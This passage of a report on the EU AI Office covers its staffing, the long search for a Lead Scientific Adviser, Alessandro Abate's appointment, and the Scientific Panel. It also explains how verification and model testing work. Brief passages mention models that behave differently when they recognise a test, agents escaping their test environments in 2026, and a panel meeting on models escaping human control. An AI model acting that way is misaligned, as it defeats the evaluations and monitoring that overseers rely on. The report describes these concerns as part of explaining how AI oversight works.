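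Reports of an expansion caused more confusion. On 31 July McNeil wrote that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office, which made it sound as if they were about to start work. Soares had reported a day earlier that the Commission had only proposed the 38 posts, and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The Commission's press release of 31 July does not mention the posts. By coincidence, the Safety Unit already had 38 people.

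The recruitment call, which reached a wider audience in August, is almost certainly part of the same expansion. It offers about 40 jobs during 2027, mainly in the Safety and Compliance units, and depends on the same budget. No official document equates the two figures, but there is no sign of a second set of posts, so adding 38 and 40 would probably count the same jobs twice.

The terms of these jobs suggest that the Commission has not solved the problems Transformer described. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. Candidates must register in the EU's recruitment database and fill in a separate form, and may then have to take a multiple-choice test and attend an interview. According to the call, applicants' details will go into a database for people interested in the "Platforms directorate", a different part of DG CONNECT, presumably because somebody reused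 an older text.

The range of skills is more encouraging. The Commission is looking for specialists in areas such as model evaluation, security, computing hardware and forecasting, along with lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. In *L'AI Office si rafforza*, the Italian journalist De Biase (2026) took the technical profiles as a sign that the Commission wants to understand the models themselves as well as check their formal compliance with the law. He also welcomed the search for social scientists, but found the forecasting profile a little too quantitative.

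Even with all 40 recruits, the two enforcement units would have only about 110 people by the end of 2027 if nobody leaves. Axel Voss, one of the three MEPs who asked about the choice of director, argued in December 2024 that these units needed at least 200. Eight think tanks later asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item. It gives the current enforcement team as 36 people, roughly the size of the Safety Unit alone, so the think tanks' figure may not cover the same staff as Voss's.

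Neither Voss nor the think tanks published a calculation of how many people each task requires, so their numbers are better read as political demands than as estimates. Still, it is hard to dispute that more staff are needed. The Safety Unit has fewer than 50 people to follow all the leading AI companies, test their models and investigate incidents, and by October Uuk was reporting criticism of the Commission over the pace and resources of enforcement.

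## The search for a Lead Scientific Adviser

The Commission took just over two years to find a Lead Scientific Adviser, longer than for either of the other two posts. It looked first among EU officials, found nobody suitable and then advertised the job to outsiders. Applications closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate until 31 July 2026.

### The job and its terms

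The adviser leads the scientific approach to general-purpose models across the Office's work and must keep that work rigorous. The main task is testing and evaluating models, working closely with the AI Safety Unit. The organisation chart on the European Commission's page about the Office places the adviser beside the units, not in charge of one. Delescluse can therefore assign specialists to tests, but the adviser presumably has to persuade him or Sioli to change a test.

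The European Commission's *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reference COM/2024/10456, sets out the formal terms. The post is at grade AD13, for a temporary agent (someone on a contract, not a career official). Candidates could apply from 15 November until midday on 13 December 2024.

A website on the AI Act run by the Future of Life Institute summarised the entry requirements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024), applicants needed:

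- citizenship of an EU member state
- a university degree or diploma
- at least 15 years of professional experience
- knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another
- to be below the regular retirement age

These conditions are fairly standard for senior Commission jobs and only determine who may apply. None of them concerns AI.

The same website estimated the basic salary at €13,500 to €15,000 a month, or roughly €160,000 to €180,000 a year. That is probably more than most European professors earn, but far less than leading AI companies such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind would offer someone with the same skills.

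### From an internal search to an open one

In June 2024, Agence Europe's source suggested that a name might come that summer, but none did. *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported on 3 September that the Commission was trying to fill the post with an official from the EU institutions, although it had originally announced that it would recruit externally.

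The internal search failed within weeks. Bertuzzi (2024) reported on 25 October, in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*, that the Commission would consider outsiders after finding no suitable official. He added that "internal political dynamics" had initially held up the post. The phrase could refer to a dispute over nationality, a favoured internal candidate or something else, and no other known report explains it.

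The public vacancy drew "dozens of applications". In May 2025, five months after the deadline, a senior official at the Office said that recruitment was still going on (Kroet, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). The Code of Practice had just missed its deadline of 2 May. The Commission blamed requests for longer consultations, and there is no evidence that the vacancy contributed. Still, it was a bad time to be without an adviser, because the Code's safety chapter was about to settle which model evaluations companies would have to carry out.

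The adviser's post was still empty when Bertuzzi reported Delescluse's appointment in December 2025. The Commission has never explained why. It may have rejected all the applicants, or its preferred candidate may have turned the job down. It is also unclear whether Abate applied in 2024 or entered the process later. There is no known second vacancy notice.

In the meantime, the Office had technical help from the specialists in its Safety Unit. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that DG CONNECT also had support from ENISA, to which Anthropic had offered access to its Mythos model. But ENISA specialises in cybersecurity, which is only one of the risks the Office has to assess.

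### The argument against hiring an insider

Petropoulos and Reddel, who both worked at the think tank Centre for Future Generations, publicly criticised the internal search. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, they argued that the Commission should invite leading scientists to apply. They wrote it more than 100 days after the Office was set up, so probably in September or October 2024.

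They thought it highly unlikely that the EU institutions already employed a suitable person. Expertise in advanced AI was scarce throughout the EU, and a good candidate could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at a leading company. They also expected that without a well-qualified scientific leader, the Office would struggle to attract the excellent people it needed at every level to judge whether models posed systemic risks.

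Their evidence came from Britain and the United States, whose AI safety institutes had recruited former DeepMind and OpenAI researchers. Within three months of its founding, the British institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. The American institute had appointed Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as head of AI safety in a similar time.

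Some people suspected that the Commission's rules prevented it from seeking outside scientists. If so, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote, the Office might have to confine itself to regulation and leave the promotion of AI to a new research institution, the "CERN for AI" that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had proposed that July.

The Commission is not known to have replied to the article. It opened the post, as the article had urged, but there is no evidence that the article influenced the decision. The November vacancy also dispelled the suspicion about the rules.

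They were right that insiders were scarce, since the Commission looked for one and didn't find one. The case for an insider was also weaker here than for Sioli's job, because an adviser who doesn't manage a unit has less need to know the Commission's procedures.

Their prediction about recruitment is less well supported. The Safety Unit attracted specialists from Google and the British institute while it had no adviser. A famous scientist might have attracted more or better people, but the Office could clearly recruit some good researchers without one. Opening the post did not fill it quickly either, since another 21 months passed between the report of the wider search and the announcement of Abate.

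Britain's institute kept growing, and Transformer counted Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI among the institute's top hires. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left shortly after President Trump took office in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The new administration also restructured the institute. A prominent scientist can help an institution start quickly but cannot protect it from a change of government. The AI Office has more protection because its enforcement duties are set out in EU law.

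### Must the adviser be European?

The entry requirements included EU citizenship, but in May 2025 the Commission told Kroet only that it would *prefer* a European. Both statements are compatible with the staff rules, which require candidates to be nationals of a member state unless the appointing authority authorises an exception. The rule is in Article 12 of the Conditions of Employment of Other Servants for temporary agents and Article 28 of the Staff Regulations for permanent officials.

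Staff at the Commission, including the AI Office, normally have to be European citizens. This shrinks the pool of candidates, but the Commission can make exceptions when it needs particular skills. Transformer therefore overstated the rule when it wrote that everyone there has to be a European citizen.

In 2023 the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American economist at Yale, as its chief competition economist. According to Kroet, the job would have given her a say in fines and other sanctions on large technology companies under the EU's digital markets rules. President Emmanuel Macron of France and others criticised the choice of a non-European. The Commission answered that EU rules let the institutions employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions, depending on the needs of the service, but Scott Morton withdrew. Her earlier consulting work for big technology companies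 had also drawn criticism.

Most of the leading general-purpose models come from American companies, and the Lead Scientific Adviser's view of a model could affect whether the Commission acts against its provider. An American candidate with experience at one of those companies would have faced both of the objections raised against Scott Morton. The Commission could legally have appointed someone like Christiano, but after 2023 it had good political reasons not to.

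Abate did not need an exception because he is Italian. The rule concerns citizenship, not residence, so he could come from a British university.

### The appointment of Alessandro Abate

The first known official announcement of Abate's appointment is the press release on the start of enforcement, issued on 31 July 2026. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report from the same day, quotes the release but does not mention Abate. The omission is understandable, since the release gave the appointment only two sentences under the heading "Scientific support" and a short paragraph of background.

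According to the European Commission, he has an international reputation for research on making AI systems safe and checking that they behave as intended. He earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 2007, did research at Stanford and at SRI International, an American research institute, and taught at TU Delft in the Netherlands before Oxford. The Commission mentions no job at a company that builds advanced models. He is the outside scientist Petropoulos and Reddel had asked for, but without the industry background of their British and American examples.

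The Commission's press release also described the job a little differently from the vacancy notice. Under the notice, the adviser would *lead* the scientific approach, with a particular focus on testing. According to the press release, Abate will *support* the scientific work, "including innovation and adoption, as well as model testing and evaluation". This may just be loose drafting, but if the difference is real, he has less authority and a wider range of tasks than the Commission first planned.

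The University of Oxford published its own undated notice, probably around 10 August. The item numbered just before it on the department's website, the University of Oxford's *Research Assistant on AI Safety* (2026), is dated 10 August. Neither Oxford nor the Commission gave his start date, contract length or working hours.

The Commission presented him as joining from Oxford and did not mention his move to Cambridge. In March, Cambridge University Reporter's *Vacancies, appointments, etc* (2026) announced his election as Professor of Control Engineering at Cambridge from 6 April 2026. St Hugh's College's *St Hugh’s Fellow elected to the Professorship of Control Engineering* (2026), published a week before the Commission's announcement, confirmed that he would leave Oxford for Cambridge but remain with the college until the end of 2027.

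There is no public explanation of how these commitments fit together. He may have delayed the move to Cambridge, or the Brussels job may be part-time. EU staff can do outside work with permission, so an academic post is not necessarily a problem. But how many days a week he spends on the Office's models would matter a good deal, given how long the Office went without an adviser.

### Verification and control

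Abate works on the verification and control of stochastic systems, whose behaviour depends partly on chance. Verification means proving mathematically that a system will meet a requirement, or will do so with at least a certain probability. Control means designing the part that steers the system so that the proof succeeds. Typical applications are in cars, energy and space, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Alessandro Abate*.

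A simple calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose a warehouse robot works for 60 minutes, and the "bad state" is a collision with a shelf. In any minute on its planned path, the robot has at most a 1% chance of drifting off. Once off the path, it spends the next minute returning and has at most a 5% chance of hitting a shelf before it gets back. The chance that it drifts off in one particular minute and then collides is therefore at most:

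0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

The robot has at most 60 opportunities to begin such an accident, so the chance of a collision during the hour is at most:

60 × 0.0005 = 0.03, or 3%.

The true figure is slightly below the upper limit of 3%, because this sum also counts minutes in which the robot is already off its path or has already crashed. If the owner will accept only 1%, an engineer can improve the steering until the chance of a collision after drifting is at most 1.5%. The limit then falls to 60 × 0.01 × 0.015 = 0.009, or 0.9%.

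This calculation doesn't require running the robot, but the answer is only as accurate as the two probabilities used. Real problems are much harder. AIhub's *Alessandro Abate* lists his speciality as stochastic hybrid systems, which combine gradual changes, such as in speed or temperature, with sudden switches between modes. Such a system can be in infinitely many states, so researchers need more advanced methods to find a limit that holds for all of them.

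Evaluators testing a language model usually have no reliable set of probabilities to start from, so they run the model many times and count the failures. If 300 independent attempts produce no dangerous answer, they can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

That conclusion applies only to the kind of prompts in the test. A malicious user will look for the prompt that works, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The bad state is also much harder to define. Sensors can detect a collision, but experts may disagree about whether an answer gives meaningful help to someone building a weapon.

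The two fields are closer when a model works as an agent, taking many actions. As with the robot, a small risk at each step can add up to a large one over a long task. Engineers may also be able to prove something about the software around the agent, such as which files and networks it can reach, even if they cannot prove much about the model itself. Such proofs would be relevant to the 2026 incidents in which agents escaped from their test environments.

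Abate has been moving in this direction. In *Alessandro Abate*, a Future of Life Institute profile from its network of researchers on existential risk, he wrote that safety assurance would become more important for systems in which several agents interact, particularly when humans are involved. According to the University of Cambridge's *Alessandro Abate appointed to the Professorship of Control Engineering*, his overall aim is to provide formal guarantees for increasingly complex AI agents. No one can yet give such guarantees for a whole frontier model, so for now his training may be most useful for judging whether a company's test results support its safety claims.

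### The adviser and the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel also gives the Office scientific advice, but its members are independent experts, not employees. The Commission set the panel's size at 60 in consultation with the member states' representatives on the AI Board, according to its call for candidates (European Commission, 2025). It appointed the members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

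| | Lead Scientific Adviser | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | One person | 60 experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| Status | Job inside the AI Office | Independent, in a personal capacity |
| Basis | The Commission's staff rules | Article 68 of the AI Act |
| Term | Not published for Abate | 24 months, renewable |
| Advises | The AI Office | The AI Office and national authorities |
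| Nationality | EU citizen, unless the Commission makes an exception | At most three members per country; 13 of the 60 come from outside the EU |

The panel can formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, and it advises on how to classify and evaluate models. It also brings in people whom the Commission could not easily hire. The Commission's list of members includes Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian and one of the best-known AI researchers, and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work at OpenAI. The panel therefore gives the Office some of the industry experience that Petropoulos and Reddel wanted, though from part-time outsiders.

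On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen about models escaping human control, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI that improves itself. According to the European Commission, the panel then contributed questions to the requests for information that the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 November it met in person for the first time and discussed its initial work on evaluations and on several types of risk.

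Abate was one of the panel's original members. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, congratulated him on his selection in June, two months before the Commission announced his job at the Office. The panel's official page still listed him when it was last updated, on 5 November. The Commission has not said whether he left the panel or holds both roles, and it may not have removed his name from the page if he left.

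The answer matters because Article 68 bars panel members from taking instructions from anyone in their work for the panel, whereas an adviser inside the Office has superiors. If Abate holds both roles, he belongs to a body that is supposed to advise his own employer from the outside.
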